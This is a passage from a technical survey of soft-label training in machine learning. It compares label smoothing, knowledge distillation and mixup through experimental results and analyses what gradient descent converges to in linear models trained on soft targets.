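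Sultan tested this by fine-tuning DistilBERT, a compact language model, on four text classification tasks, with its larger relative BERT as the teacher and a temperature of 1. On all four tasks, distillation lowered the average entropy of the test predictions compared with hard labels, while label smoothing raised it. On a paraphrase recognition task, for example, the entropy was 0.112 with hard labels, 0.690 with label smoothing and 0.055 with distillation. When Sultan reversed the roles and BERT learned from DistilBERT, entropy rose on three of the four tasks, but far less than with label smoothing.

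The contrast is this large partly because of the smoothing strength. With two classes, entropy can't exceed log 2 (0.693), so a value of 0.690 means the smoothed model gave the two answers nearly equal probability. Sultan chose the smoothing strength by validation accuracy from values between 0.1 and 0.9, and the chosen value must have been near 0.9 here. The usual 0.1 would give a target entropy of 0.20, which is still higher than the 0.112 for hard labels, so the effect would be in the same direction. Sultan also ran only one random seed per setting, which matters more for the accuracy figures than for entropy gaps of this size.

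A student that learns from a confident teacher at temperature 1 becomes confident too. This counts against the popular inference, drawn from the shared formula, that distillation should inherit most of label smoothing's benefits, including less overconfidence. *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation* (2020) suggests this and describes distillation as an adaptive version of label smoothing.

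### Mixup as smoothing plus a change of input

Carratino, Cissé and colleagues proved an exact link between mixup and label smoothing in *On Mixup Regularization* (2020). The mixup loss averages over all pairs of training examples and all mixing weights λ. Every pair comes up in both orders, and λ is as likely as 1 − λ, so we can always list the example with the larger weight first without changing the loss. That weight, θ, lies between ½ and 1 and has average θ̄.

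Now hold the first example fixed, with input x and hard label y, and average over its partners and over θ. If x̄ and ȳ are the average input and average label in the training set, the averages for the blended input and label are

x̃ = x̄ + θ̄(x − x̄) and ỹ = ȳ + θ̄(y − ȳ).

The input x̃ and the label ỹ have both shrunk towards their dataset means by the same factor. Each actual blend is x̃ plus noise δ, with the label ỹ plus noise ε, and both noises average zero. So mixup is ordinary training on shrunken inputs with smoothed labels, plus noise on both. The smoothed label ỹ is exactly what label smoothing gives with strength 1 − θ̄ and the class frequencies as the smoothing distribution, which is the distribution Szegedy and colleagues originally proposed.

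The implied strength follows from the mixup parameter α, which sets how evenly the examples blend.

| Mixup α | Average weight θ̄ of the main example | Implied smoothing strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| very large | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues used mixup with α = 0.2, which therefore gives almost exactly the smoothing strength of 0.1 that Szegedy and colleagues used. Current recipes that combine mixup at α = 0.8 with label smoothing of 0.1 smooth the labels twice, for a total strength of about 0.31 on the mixup batches.

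Mixup differs from label smoothing in its noise, because δ and ε are correlated. If the partner image is a ship, the input moves towards that image and the label towards "ship" by the same proportion. Jittering the images would add noise only to the inputs, and random relabelling would add it only to the labels.

To see what correlated noise does, Carratino and colleagues replaced the loss around each shrunken example with a quadratic approximation and averaged over the noise. This adds penalty terms to the loss. With two classes and a single input feature, the terms that involve the model's slope combine into

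½ · v · s² · Var(δ) − s · Cov(δ, ε),

where s is how fast the logit difference changes with the input, and v = p(1 − p) for a predicted probability p. The first part makes steep slopes costly. The second rewards a slope in the direction in which the labels change. Their sum is smallest when

v · s = Cov(δ, ε) / Var(δ).

The left side is how fast the predicted probability changes with the input, and the right side is the slope of a least-squares line from inputs to labels. Mixup therefore pulls the model's slope towards that of the least-squares line, whereas dropout, Carratino and colleagues' comparison, pulls it towards zero. Another term penalizes or rewards the model's curvature, depending on the sign of the prediction error, and is zero for linear models.

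The smoothed labels also keep the quadratic slope penalty from vanishing. The penalty fades as p approaches 0 or 1, because v goes to zero, but a target of 0.9 for the correct class keeps v around 0.09. Carratino and colleagues suggest that this interaction between the labels and the penalty may explain why blending the inputs without the labels does poorly.

The approximation strictly holds only for small noise, and mixup's noise is often large. But when Carratino and colleagues trained LeNet on CIFAR-10 with the approximate loss, the training and test curves closely followed those of real mixup. They had to drop the curvature term because it made training unstable, so the experiment mainly supports the smoothing and slope terms.

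The decomposition also led to a testable prediction. If a mixup model has learned from shrunken inputs and smoothed labels, then shrinking the test inputs in the same way and undoing the smoothing of the output should improve its predictions. For balanced classes, undoing the smoothing just means multiplying the logits by 1/θ̄. On ImageNet with α = 0.5, this correction raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 77.66% to 77.80% and cut its expected calibration error from 0.071 to 0.028. With α = 0.25, the calibration error rose slightly, from 0.024 to 0.029. The same correction always hurt networks trained without mixup, which is good evidence that it undoes something mixup does. However, on ImageNet photographs with added blur, noise and other corruptions, it lowered the accuracy of the α = 0.5 model from 47.6% to 47.2%.

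For a linear model with squared error, Carratino and colleagues proved that mixup has the same solution as ordinary least squares. Mixup shrinks inputs and labels by the same factor, which doesn't change the best-fitting line, and neither does the noise it adds. Mixup's effect on a classifier therefore depends on the softmax, the nonlinearity of the network, or both.

The equivalence with label smoothing is also limited, because the smoothed label ỹ is an average over partners, while the network trains on one blend at a time. With more than two classes, each blend still has a sparse target. If the network can distinguish the blends, it need not treat them as noisy copies of one smoothed example. So the exact rewriting doesn't make theorems about label smoothing apply to mixup.

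### Soft labels as estimates of the true class probabilities

Another way to unify the methods is to treat each label as an estimate of the true class probabilities. Suppose that, of all the photographs that look just like a particular blurry one, 70% show cats and 30% show ships. Those are the photograph's true class probabilities, often called Bayes probabilities, and its hard label in the dataset is a single draw from them. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* that a good teacher helps because its probabilities are a less noisy estimate of the true ones than the hard label is.

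If a photograph's true probabilities are 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for ship, a model that predicts 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for ship has a loss of 0.51 when the label is "cat" and 0.92 when it is "ship". With the true probabilities as the target, the loss is always 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 0.92 = 0.63. Both losses have the same expected value, but the second doesn't depend on which label was sampled. Menon and colleagues proved that for any fixed model, the variance of the average training loss is no higher with true probabilities than with hard labels. The variances are equal only if the labels are certain or the model's loss is the same for every possible label.

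They checked this on artificial two-class data in ten dimensions, where they knew the true probabilities. They trained a linear student on between 5 and 500 examples. The student trained on the true probabilities was clearly more accurate than the one trained on hard labels when there were few examples, and the gap shrank as the number of examples grew.

Real teachers don't know the true probabilities. Menon and colleagues bounded how far the distilled training loss can be from the loss on the whole population, assuming that teacher and student train on separate data. The expected squared gap is at most

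(1/N) × (variance of the distilled loss per example) + C × (average distance between the teacher's probabilities and the true ones)²,

where N is the number of examples and C is a constant. With a lot of data the second part dominates, so what matters is how good the teacher's probabilities are. The teacher's accuracy is a different quantity. A network can pick the right class more often and still be badly overconfident.

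In a CIFAR-100 experiment, they trained teacher ResNets with between 8 and 56 layers and distilled each into an 8-layer student. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their test log-loss and calibration error got worse, and the 14-layer teacher produced the best student. On an artificial problem, they also built teachers with identical accuracy but differently distorted probabilities, and the student did best with undistorted probabilities.

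Temperature fits this account because it can correct a teacher's overconfidence. When Menon and colleagues distilled a 32-layer ResNet into a 14-layer one on CIFAR-100, the teacher's probabilities were closest to the test labels at a temperature of 2. The student did best at 3, so the theory's prediction was close but not exact. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) notes that this account omits the temperature on the student's side, and argues that it doesn't explain why minimizing the lower-variance loss should raise the student's accuracy.

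Label smoothing can be understood the same way. It biases every label towards the uniform distribution, which is usually wrong, but it also multiplies the random part, the hard label, by 1 − α. With α = 0.1, the variance from the label's randomness falls to 0.81 of its original value. Smoothed labels and the teacher's outputs are both estimates of the true class probabilities, with different mixtures of bias and variance, and the teacher's estimate is usually much better. Mixup fits this account less well, because a photograph that is 70% cat and 30% ship doesn't occur naturally and has no true class probabilities to estimate.

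On this account, distillation should help little when nearly every image has an obvious class, because there is hardly any label noise to remove. Plentiful data also reduces the benefit. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) describes a result in which the best possible teacher is the true model itself, and distillation can't beat direct training, when training examples outnumber parameters. With fewer examples than parameters, a well-chosen teacher can lower the student's error.

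### What smoothing removes from a teacher

Distillation seems to be more than a kind of smoothing, because training the teacher with label smoothing can make its student worse. Müller and colleagues found this while trying to repeat Hinton and colleagues' MNIST result. When they trained the teacher with label smoothing in place of dropout, its test errors fell from 67 to 59, but its student's rose from 74 to 91.

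They traced this to the last layer of the network. The logit for class k is the dot product of the example's last-layer features and a weight vector that acts as a template for that class. When the templates have about the same length, the logit is larger the closer the features are to the template. A smoothed target gives every wrong class the same probability, so the features have to end up close to the correct template and equally far from all the others.

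Müller and colleagues showed this by projecting the features of three classes onto the plane through their templates. With hard labels, each class formed a broad cluster, while label smoothing produced tight clusters at the corners of a regular triangle. On ImageNet, they compared toy poodles and miniature poodles with tench, a kind of fish. The hard-label network placed the poodles at varying distances from the tench cluster, and each poodle's distance indicated how tench-like it was. In the smoothed network, these distances barely varied.

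Losing the differences between examples of the same class doesn't necessarily hurt the network's own accuracy. It does hurt a student, because those differences are what distillation adds to a hard label. If all poodles have the same similarities to the other classes, for example, the teacher gives nearly the same output for each of them.

On CIFAR-10, Müller and colleagues distilled a 56-layer ResNet into AlexNet, an older and weaker network, without using the true labels. At every temperature they tried, students of a teacher trained on hard labels beat an AlexNet trained directly on smoothed labels. Students of teachers trained on smoothed labels did no better than that AlexNet, and sometimes worse, although smoothing had made the teachers more accurate. *Solvable Model for Inheriting the Regularization through Knowledge Distillation* (2020) reports a similar result in an idealized model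 that can be solved mathematically, where a student that learns only from a teacher trained on smoothed labels generalizes almost identically to one trained directly on those labels.

In *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation?* (2021), Shen and colleagues argued from experiments on image classification and translation that the general claim that label smoothing and distillation are incompatible is one-sided. Chandrasegaran and colleagues tried to reconcile the two positions in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022). They argued that distilling from a smoothed teacher at a high temperature makes the student's features for one class drift towards those of similar classes, which cancels the benefit of a more accurate teacher. They therefore recommend a low temperature with smoothed teachers.

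That advice is sensible, since raising the temperature gives more weight to the differences among the wrong classes, and smoothing damages those differences. But it can't be the whole answer, because in Müller and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, distillation from smoothed teachers already used temperature 1 and still didn't beat direct label smoothing. In every account, smoothing a teacher removes information, and whether the loss matters depends on the temperature, the student and how much accuracy the teacher gains.

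### Self-distilled targets against smoothing in language models

In the most direct recent comparison of informative and uninformative soft labels, Zhu, An and colleagues (*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, 2026) fine-tuned language models on example answers and tested whether uniform smoothing could replace a target produced by a model.

In ordinary fine-tuning, each token of the example answer is a hard label. Zhu and colleagues instead use a slowly updated copy of the model as its teacher. The teacher is no more capable than the student, but its prompt contains the question, the complete correct answer and an instruction to repeat that answer. The student is given only the question and the preceding tokens of the answer, and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each token.

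The comparison used Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on a task where it has to write correct calls to software tools. The model scored 34.0% before fine-tuning, 60.8% after fine-tuning on hard labels and 66.3% with the self-distilled targets. Uniform label smoothing, tested at five strengths from 0.03 to 0.20, beat hard labels by about three points at most and did worse at some strengths.

With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, smoothing of 0.1 gives each wrong token a probability of less than one in a million, whether it is a sensible synonym or a fragment of another language. The self-distilled targets are much more selective. Zhu and colleagues looked at positions where the teacher gave the correct token a probability of 0.85 or less, and found that the alternatives were typically paraphrases, such as "mass" for "weight", or different but reasonable next steps. The alternatives also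 depended on context. The word "Next" came up 41 times at such positions, and the teacher's most probable alternative to it took seven different values, whereas a smoothing rule that ignores context would give the same alternative every time.

A soft target that comes from a model does not always help. Zhu and colleagues trained models on questions about recent news, a subject the models had almost no knowledge of, and added a penalty for straying from the original model's probabilities. The original model was not shown the answers, and its probabilities were highly structured but wrong about this subject. A light penalty changed little, and a stronger one made the model learn much less than with hard labels.

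The comparison between label smoothing and self-distillation covers one model and one task, tool use, where self-distillation helped most. For the same model, self-distillation beat hard labels by 5.5 points on tool use, 1.6 on chemistry and 0.5 on biology, and did 0.6 points worse on physics and materials science. Label smoothing might do about as well as self-distillation on the three science tasks.

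### Labels that are mostly wrong

A soft label can be informative without being accurate. In *Learning From Biased Soft Labels*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one that studied weak teachers, asked how wrong a soft label can be and still teach something. They point out that the earlier experiments with poor teachers used a weight of 0.9 on the soft part and a temperature of 20, and that the resulting labels stayed close to the true ones. The high temperature made the teacher's probabilities nearly uniform, so the remaining 0.1 weight on the hard label was enough to keep the correct class clearly on top.

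In their theory, the unreliability degree Δ is the probability that the correct class is missing from the label's top k classes, and the ambiguity degree γ bounds how often any particular wrong class appears among those k. They proved that when Δ + γ is below 1, a student can reach any desired accuracy given enough data, if training selects a classifier whose prediction for each training example is in that example's top-k set.

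If every cat photograph had a label with 0.5 on a randomly chosen wrong class and 0.4 on "cat", the top class would always be wrong. But the wrong class would vary between photographs while "cat" always received 0.4, so a student that treats similar photographs alike would learn to predict "cat". If the wrong class were always "dog", γ would be 1 and the student would learn to predict "dog" for cats.

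To test this, Yuan, Xu and colleagues trained teachers to rank the correct class among the top few but usually not first, and to choose the other top classes at random. The labels were less than 30% accurate, but the students still did well on CIFAR-10 and somewhat less well on CIFAR-100. This was not a clean test, because after each epoch they replaced the labels with the student's own updated outputs. The biased labels only had to start the student in the right direction, and self-training could then correct them. The theorem also concerns a student that minimizes the number of errors, whereas real students minimize cross-entropy.

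### How much does softness buy by itself?

To separate the effect of softness from the effect of information about which classes look alike, we need a soft target without that information. Yuan and colleagues built one, a "virtual teacher" that gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 and splits the rest evenly among the other classes. They then soften it at a temperature of 20 or more and distil from it as usual. The table gives the CIFAR-100 gains over hard labels, in percentage points.

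| Student | Label smoothing | Virtual teacher | Real teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.94 | 2.50 | 2.67 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 0.49 | 1.75 | 1.71 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.39 | 1.49 | 1.32 |

The virtual teacher performed within 0.2 points of a real one. On ImageNet the real teacher did slightly better. ResNet-18 gained 0.18 points from label smoothing, 0.40 from the virtual teacher and 0.56 from a real teacher.

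In the AlexNet experiment, distillation beat plain label smoothing. Part of that gap may come from the form of the loss rather than the teacher's information, because plain label smoothing also did worse than the virtual teacher on small networks. With 1,000 classes, the virtual teacher's softened output is nearly uniform, at 0.0018 for the correct class and 0.0010 for each of the others. But the student's logits are also divided by 20, so the distillation term is zero when the correct logit leads by log 98,901, or 11.5, while the uniform term in label smoothing is zero at a lead of 0. The virtual teacher also has a tunable temperature, which label smoothing lacks, and this may account for some of its advantage.

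Softness alone is enough for some of the effects. Any fixed target that gives every class a nonzero probability makes the ideal logits finite, and label smoothing reduces overconfidence without using information about how the classes relate. On ordinary image classification, softness alone also seems to account for most of the accuracy that distillation adds when the teacher and student see the same data.

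Other effects need targets that carry information about each example. No constant target could have taught Hinton and colleagues' student to recognize the 3s that were missing from its training data. Teachers trained with label smoothing produce worse students in some settings because they have lost this information. In language-model fine-tuning, uniform smoothing recovered at most about half of the gain from self-distilled targets. By Menon and colleagues' argument, language and images may differ because most photographs have one right label, which leaves little noise for a good teacher to remove, while most positions in a text have several reasonable next words.

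Mixup's main benefit depends on changing the label together with the input. It needs no teacher, and soft labels alone don't produce it. The pull towards a linear fit that Carratino and colleagues describe depends entirely on this correlation, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that blending the images alone helps little. Mixup shares a finite average target with label smoothing, but its solution also depends on a penalty that label smoothing doesn't have.

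## What does gradient descent converge to in a linear model trained on soft labels?

In a linear classifier, the logit of class k is the dot product w(k)·x of that class's weight vector w(k) and the input x. We assume that the model has no intercept (a constant added to each logit), that all weights start at zero, and that each step is small and uses the whole training set. Where training ends then depends on whether the loss reaches its minimum at finite weights and, if there are many minima, on which one the updates can reach.

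### A test for a finite minimum

Start from any weights and move ever further in one fixed direction, adding t·v(k) to the weights of class k while t grows. On a training input x, the logit of class k changes by t·s(k), where s(k) = v(k)·x. The cross-entropy is log Σ exp(z(k)) − Σ q(k) z(k). For large t, the largest s dominates the first term, so the loss on this input grows at a rate of

max s(k) − Σ q(k) s(k)

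per unit of t. The second part is an average of the s values, weighted by the target q. An average can't exceed the maximum, so the rate is never negative. It is zero only if every class with a positive target probability has the largest s.

Moving the weights indefinitely in one direction eventually raises the loss without limit unless, on every training input, all classes with positive target probability tie for the largest change in logit. If they do tie and some other class has a smaller change on some input, the loss keeps falling in that direction, so no finite weights minimize it. If all classes tie on every input, the move changes no training prediction and the loss stays constant. The loss of a linear model is convex, so it has a minimum at finite weights whenever the only directions that meet the tie condition are those in which all classes tie on every input.

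With hard labels, only the correct class has positive probability, so the weights can grow without bound in a direction that gives the correct class the highest logit on every example. Such a direction exists when the data are separable, which is the case Soudry and colleagues analysed. Full-support targets give every class positive probability, so the direction would have to raise all logits equally on every training input, which leaves the predictions there unchanged. Label smoothing and ordinary distillation therefore have a finite minimum on any dataset, separable or not. With sparse targets, the weights may or may not diverge. For example, if a target puts 0.7 on "cat" and 0.3 on "ship", the weights can diverge in a direction that raises the cat and ship logits equally and above those of the other classes, provided that the same direction also works for the rest of the training set.

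### Why gradient descent reaches the smallest solution

The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights of class k is the average of (p(k) − q(k)) x over the training set, the prediction error times the input. Each step therefore adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they stay in the span of the inputs, the set of all such weighted sums. The errors also sum to zero over the classes, so the class weight vectors keep summing to zero, and so do the logits on any input.

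Suppose the training inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least as many dimensions as examples. Some weights then give every example its ideal logits, and with more dimensions than examples, infinitely many do. Only one of these solutions lies in the span and has logits that sum to zero. For every class and every training example, it satisfies

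w(k)·x = log q(k) − (1/K) Σ log q(j).

The right-hand side is the centred log target. Any other solution differs from this one by a component perpendicular to all the training inputs, by the same vector added to every class's weights, or by both. These differences are perpendicular to this solution, so by Pythagoras every other solution has a larger norm. Gradient descent therefore converges to the smallest-norm weights whose centred logits equal the centred log targets.

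Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, made this argument for linear models with a single output and any loss with a single finite best prediction for each example, such as squared error. If gradient descent reaches a minimum, it is the one closest to the starting point. Step size and batch size don't change this, and neither do the usual kinds of momentum if the weights start at zero. Two-class cross-entropy with soft labels is a loss of this type, so least-squares regression on the ideal logits would end at the same weights.

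The final weights still depend on the initial weights, however. Gradient descent never changes the part of the initial weights perpendicular to the training inputs, so that part remains in the final weights. With hard labels, it becomes negligible as the weights grow.

### Label smoothing and equal margins

In label smoothing, the log target has one value for the correct class and another for all the wrong ones. The gap between the two is

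g = log(1 + K(1 − ε)/ε),

where ε is the smoothing strength. The centred log target is g times (hard label − 1/K), so the smoothing strength enters the solution only through g. It sets the length of the weights and has no effect on their direction.

With two classes, we can again flip the sign of the inputs from the negative class and write the logit difference as a score w·x. Gradient descent converges to the equal-margin solution, the shortest w that gives every training example a score of exactly g.

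A two-point dataset, with (1, 0) in the positive class and (−3, −1) in the negative class, shows how far this can be from the maximum-margin solution. Negating the second point gives (3, 1). The shortest w that gives both examples a score of at least 1 is (1, 0), which gives the second a score of 3. Only the first example is therefore a support vector, and gradient descent on hard labels converges in direction to (1, 0).

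With ε = 0.1, the two-class targets are 0.95 and 0.05, and g = log 19 = 2.94. Solving w₁ = 2.94 and 3w₁ + w₂ = 2.94 gives the weights (2.94, −5.89), which point 63 degrees away from the maximum-margin direction. Changing ε to 0.01 gives (5.29, −10.59), and changing it to 0.2 gives (2.20, −4.39), both in the same direction as the solution for ε = 0.1.

The large negative second weight lowers the second example's score. The first step of gradient descent points along the sum of the flipped inputs, (4, 1). In that direction, the second example's score grows by 13 for every 4 of the first's, so it reaches 2.94 when the first's is only about 0.9. Once the second score passes 2.94, that example's error changes sign, and its part of the gradient pushes the weights back while the first example's part still pushes them forward. Both scores can equal 2.94 only when the second weight is well below zero.

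The two solutions can classify new inputs differently. At (1, 1), the hard-label direction gives a positive score, and the smoothed solution gives −2.94. The two training examples aren't enough to determine which is right.

The endpoint has the same direction for every ε > 0, so it jumps by 63 degrees between no smoothing and the slightest smoothing. After a finite training run, the direction changes more gradually with ε. A weakly smoothed target produces almost the same gradient as a hard label until the scores come close to g. Convergence near the minimum is also slow, because the curvature of the loss there is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 for ε = 0.1 and 0.0005 for ε = 0.001. In the two-point example with a step size of 1, the remaining error eventually halves about every 320 steps for ε = 0.1 and about every 30,000 steps for ε = 0.001. A short run with very light smoothing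 can therefore stop much closer to the hard-label path than to its own limit.

### Distillation from a linear teacher

In distillation, if both models use the same temperature, the centred log targets equal the teacher's centred logits. With linearly independent inputs, a linear student converges to the smallest weights that reproduce the teacher's logits on the training set. This is true for any teacher, including a deep network.

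If the teacher is linear too, the result is simpler. Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, studied a two-class linear student that starts from zero and learns only from a linear teacher's probabilities. With n examples in d dimensions, they proved that the student converges to

- the teacher's own weights, if n ≥ d;
- the projection of the teacher's weights onto the span of the inputs, if n < d.

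This holds with probability 1 when the inputs come from a distribution with a density, since such inputs are almost never linearly dependent. The theorem assumes an infinitesimal step size, so overshooting isn't an issue.

The proof also gives the rate of convergence. Within the span of the inputs, and in the region that training can reach, the curvature of the loss is at least some positive constant. The slope can therefore be small only when the loss is close to its minimum, so the gap between the loss and its minimum shrinks by at least a constant factor per unit of training time. The squared distance to the final weights is at most a constant times this gap, so it also decays at least exponentially, far faster than the 1/log t rate for hard labels.

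In the two-point example, a teacher with weights (2, 0) gives scores of 2 and 6. The student must satisfy w₁ = 2 and 3w₁ + w₂ = 6, so its weights are also (2, 0). If we add a third coordinate that is 0 in both examples and change the teacher's weights to (2, 0, 5), its scores on the training data don't change. The targets therefore don't depend on the 5, and the student ends at (2, 0, 0). On a new input (1, 0, −1), the teacher's score is −3 and the student's is 2.

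When the inputs point evenly in all directions, the projection keeps on average a fraction n/d of the teacher's squared length. With half as many examples as dimensions, the student's direction is then about 45 degrees from the teacher's, and the two disagree on about a quarter of new inputs. They agree more often on most data. Phuong and Lampert show that the student's risk falls faster when the inputs tend to line up with the teacher's weights, and faster still when a gap separates the classes. They also prove that more training data always lowers the expected risk, because a larger span can only bring the projection closer to the teacher.

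The theorem extends to deep linear networks, in which the weight vector is a product of several matrices. These networks can represent only linear functions, but gradient descent takes a different path than it does when it trains the weight vector directly. It can't start from zero, because all gradients vanish there. If it starts from small weights with matching sizes in neighbouring layers, it still recovers the teacher when n ≥ d, and otherwise ends within a chosen distance of the projection. A smaller distance requires smaller initial weights.

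The recovery result holds only if the student trains only on the teacher's outputs. Adding Hinton and colleagues' second loss, on the true labels, moves the minimum. If the two-point student trains on an equal mixture of the teacher's probabilities and the true labels, the ideal scores rise from 2 and 6 to 2.76 and 6.69. The student's weights become (2.76, −1.58), 30 degrees from the teacher's. The scores increase by about the same amount for both examples (0.76 and 0.69), and an equal increase in every score moves the weights along the equal-margin direction.

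### Sparse targets: one part converges, another diverges

Language modeling gives a natural example of sparse soft labels. The words "She is excellent at her role as a" may appear many times in a corpus, followed sometimes by "doctor" and sometimes by "lawyer", but never by "run". Averaging the hard labels over these occurrences gives a soft target equal to the observed frequency of each next token. Tokens that never follow these words have a target of exactly 0.

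Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, asks where gradient descent goes on such targets when only the last layer trains and each context has a fixed vector as its input. The answer requires two conditions on the data:

- Some finite weights reproduce the log-odds, log(q(k)/q(j)), between any two tokens that do follow a context.
- Some direction ties all the tokens that follow a context and puts every other token at least 1 below them, for every context at once.

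The second condition is a strict form of the tie in the finite-minimum test. Both conditions hold when the contexts are linearly independent and there are more dimensions than distinct contexts.

Thrampoulidis proves that, under these conditions, the weights split into two parts. One part lies in the subspace of weights that affect the logit gaps between tokens with positive targets, and it converges to a finite limit that fits the log-odds exactly. The other part is perpendicular to this subspace and grows without limit, in the direction that maximizes the margin between the tokens that follow a context and those that don't, while keeping the logits of the tokens that follow it equal.

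For example, a single input of length 1 might have targets of 0.7 for cat, 0.3 for ship and 0 for truck. The finite part gives logits of 0.42, −0.42 and 0, so the gap between cat and ship is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. The growing part adds c/3, c/3 and −2c/3, where c keeps increasing. The cat–ship gap therefore stays at 0.85, while the truck logit falls further and further below the other two.

The growing part depends only on which tokens follow which contexts, and the frequencies affect only the finite part. Thrampoulidis illustrates this with three contexts in two dimensions and a vocabulary of five words, three of which follow each context. One word follows only the first context, and its weight vector ends up pointing almost straight at that context. Each of the other words follows two contexts, and its vector ends up between those two contexts. The theorem can hold with fewer dimensions than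 contexts, as it does here, as long as the two conditions are met.

The hard-label result is the special case of the theorem in which each context has only one possible token, so there are no log-odds to fit and only the margin part remains. When the targets give every token nonzero probability, only the finite part remains, and it is the smallest-norm solution. Distillation from a teacher's top K tokens falls between these cases if the student's softmax covers the whole vocabulary.

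It is less clear how much of this applies to a real language model. Its training text has far more distinct contexts than the model has dimensions, so the simple sufficient condition fails. Thrampoulidis points out that a nonlinear model could get the needed flexibility from its other parameters, but the theorem doesn't cover training them.

### Mixup: sparse targets with a finite minimum

Mixup usually leads to finite weights, even though its targets are sparse when there are more than two classes. The weights could diverge only along a direction that gives "cat" and "ship" equal logits on every blend λx + (1 − λ)x′ of a cat x and a ship x′ that can occur in training. The difference between these two logits is linear in λ, so if λ takes at least two values, the difference is zero for every λ, including λ = 1, the unmixed cat. The cat also mixes with examples of every other class, so all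 the classes must tie on the cat, and likewise on every other training example. Moving the weights along such a direction adds the same amount to every class's logit on a given example, which changes neither the predictions nor the loss. The loss therefore has a minimum at finite weights.

The loss still can't reach the entropy of its targets, because the ideal gap between the cat and ship logits is log(λ/(1 − λ)), which curves sharply as λ approaches 0 or 1, while a linear model's gap can only vary linearly with λ.

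Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied the two-class case in *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-Style Training*, assuming that λ has a symmetric distribution, such as mixup's Beta(α, α). They proved that if the maximum-margin solution gives every training example the same margin, then any weights that minimize the mixup loss and lie in the span of the inputs are a rescaled copy of that solution.

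The proof starts with one pair of examples from opposite classes, with scores u and v. Because λ and 1 − λ are equally likely, swapping u and v leaves the average loss unchanged. The loss is strictly convex, so it has only one minimum, which must have u = v. This common score depends only on the distribution of λ. Since the inputs are linearly independent, a single weight vector can give every pair this score, and that vector is the equal-margin solution.

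Blends of two examples from the same class have hard labels, so their loss keeps falling as the scores grow. Chidambaram and colleagues set these blends aside on the grounds that an equal-margin solution is already optimal for them, a step that needs correcting. If the two classes are the same size, the blends increase both margins equally. If one class has more examples, it has more same-class blends and ends up with a larger margin. The theorem is therefore exact for balanced classes and approximate otherwise.

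In the two-point example, where the classes are balanced, mixup with α = 1 gives weights of (3.54, −7.08). Without the same-class blends, the common score would be about 2.6 instead of 3.54, but the direction would still be (1, −2).

The symmetry argument also works for K > 2 classes of equal size. Swapping two examples of the same class, or relabelling the classes, leaves the mixup loss unchanged, so its only minimum treats all examples and all wrong classes alike. The centred logits are then a constant times (hard label − 1/K), as in label smoothing. With balanced classes and linearly independent inputs, mixup and label smoothing therefore give a linear model weights that point in the same direction and differ only in length.

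Blending only at midpoints is an exception. If λ is always ½, the cat and ship logits need to tie only at the midpoint between each pair, not along the whole segment. In the two-class case, the equal-margin direction produces these ties while raising the score of every unmixed example, so the loss has no finite minimum. In the two-point example, the weights grow forever along (1, −2). Mixup approaches this case as α goes to infinity. At α = 1,024, nearly every blend is close to even, but the common score in the example is still finite, at about 7.3.

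Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup*, proved a related result for data in which each class has two features and every example contains both in varying proportions. A linear model that weights all these features equally, and gives no positive weight to the features of other classes, approaches the lowest possible midpoint-mixup loss as its weights grow to infinity. If the mixing distribution produces more than one blend, its loss stays a fixed amount above the minimum, because no linear function can match the curved ideal gap. They still expect a linear model trained with ordinary mixup to learn both features about equally for any reasonable mixing distribution.

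The table collects the results for the two-point example.

| Training targets | Final weights | Scores of the two examples | Angle from the hard-label direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | (1, 0), length grows forever | Grow in the ratio 1 to 3 | 0° |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | (2.94, −5.89) | 2.94 and 2.94 | 63° |
| Teacher (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 and 6 | 0° |
| Teacher (2, 0) and true labels, mixed equally | (2.76, −1.58) | 2.76 and 6.69 | 30° |
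| Mixup, α = 1 | (3.54, −7.08) | 3.54 and 3.54 | 63° |
| Mixup, midpoints only | (1, −2), length grows forever | Grow equally | 63° |

### When equal margins are also maximum margins

The equal-margin and maximum-margin solutions coincide when every training example is a support vector. The maximum-margin solution is always a weighted sum of the flipped inputs with non-negative weights. If the equal-margin solution for a given dataset can also be written this way, the two solutions are the same.

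In the two-point example, (1, −2) = 7 × (1, 0) − 2 × (3, 1). The prediction for the second example overshot its target, and that example ended up with a negative weight, so the solutions differ.

In very high dimensions, random inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other, so they hardly interfere and the weights come out positive. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues turned this into a precise condition in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (2020). In the version that Chidambaram and colleagues use, the inputs are standard Gaussian vectors, and all n of them are support vectors with probability at least 1 − 2/n if

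d > 10 n ln n + n − 1.

For 100 examples, this means more than 4,700 dimensions. For 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, it means about 5.5 million, but a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 pixel values.

The factor of 10 is probably larger than necessary, but the logarithm is needed. An example's weight is roughly proportional to 1 minus the combined interference from all the other examples, which is random with a typical size of √(n/d). The largest of n such interference terms is about √((2n ln n)/d), and it must stay below 1 for every weight to be positive. That suggests a threshold near d = 2n ln n, or about 920 dimensions for 100 examples.

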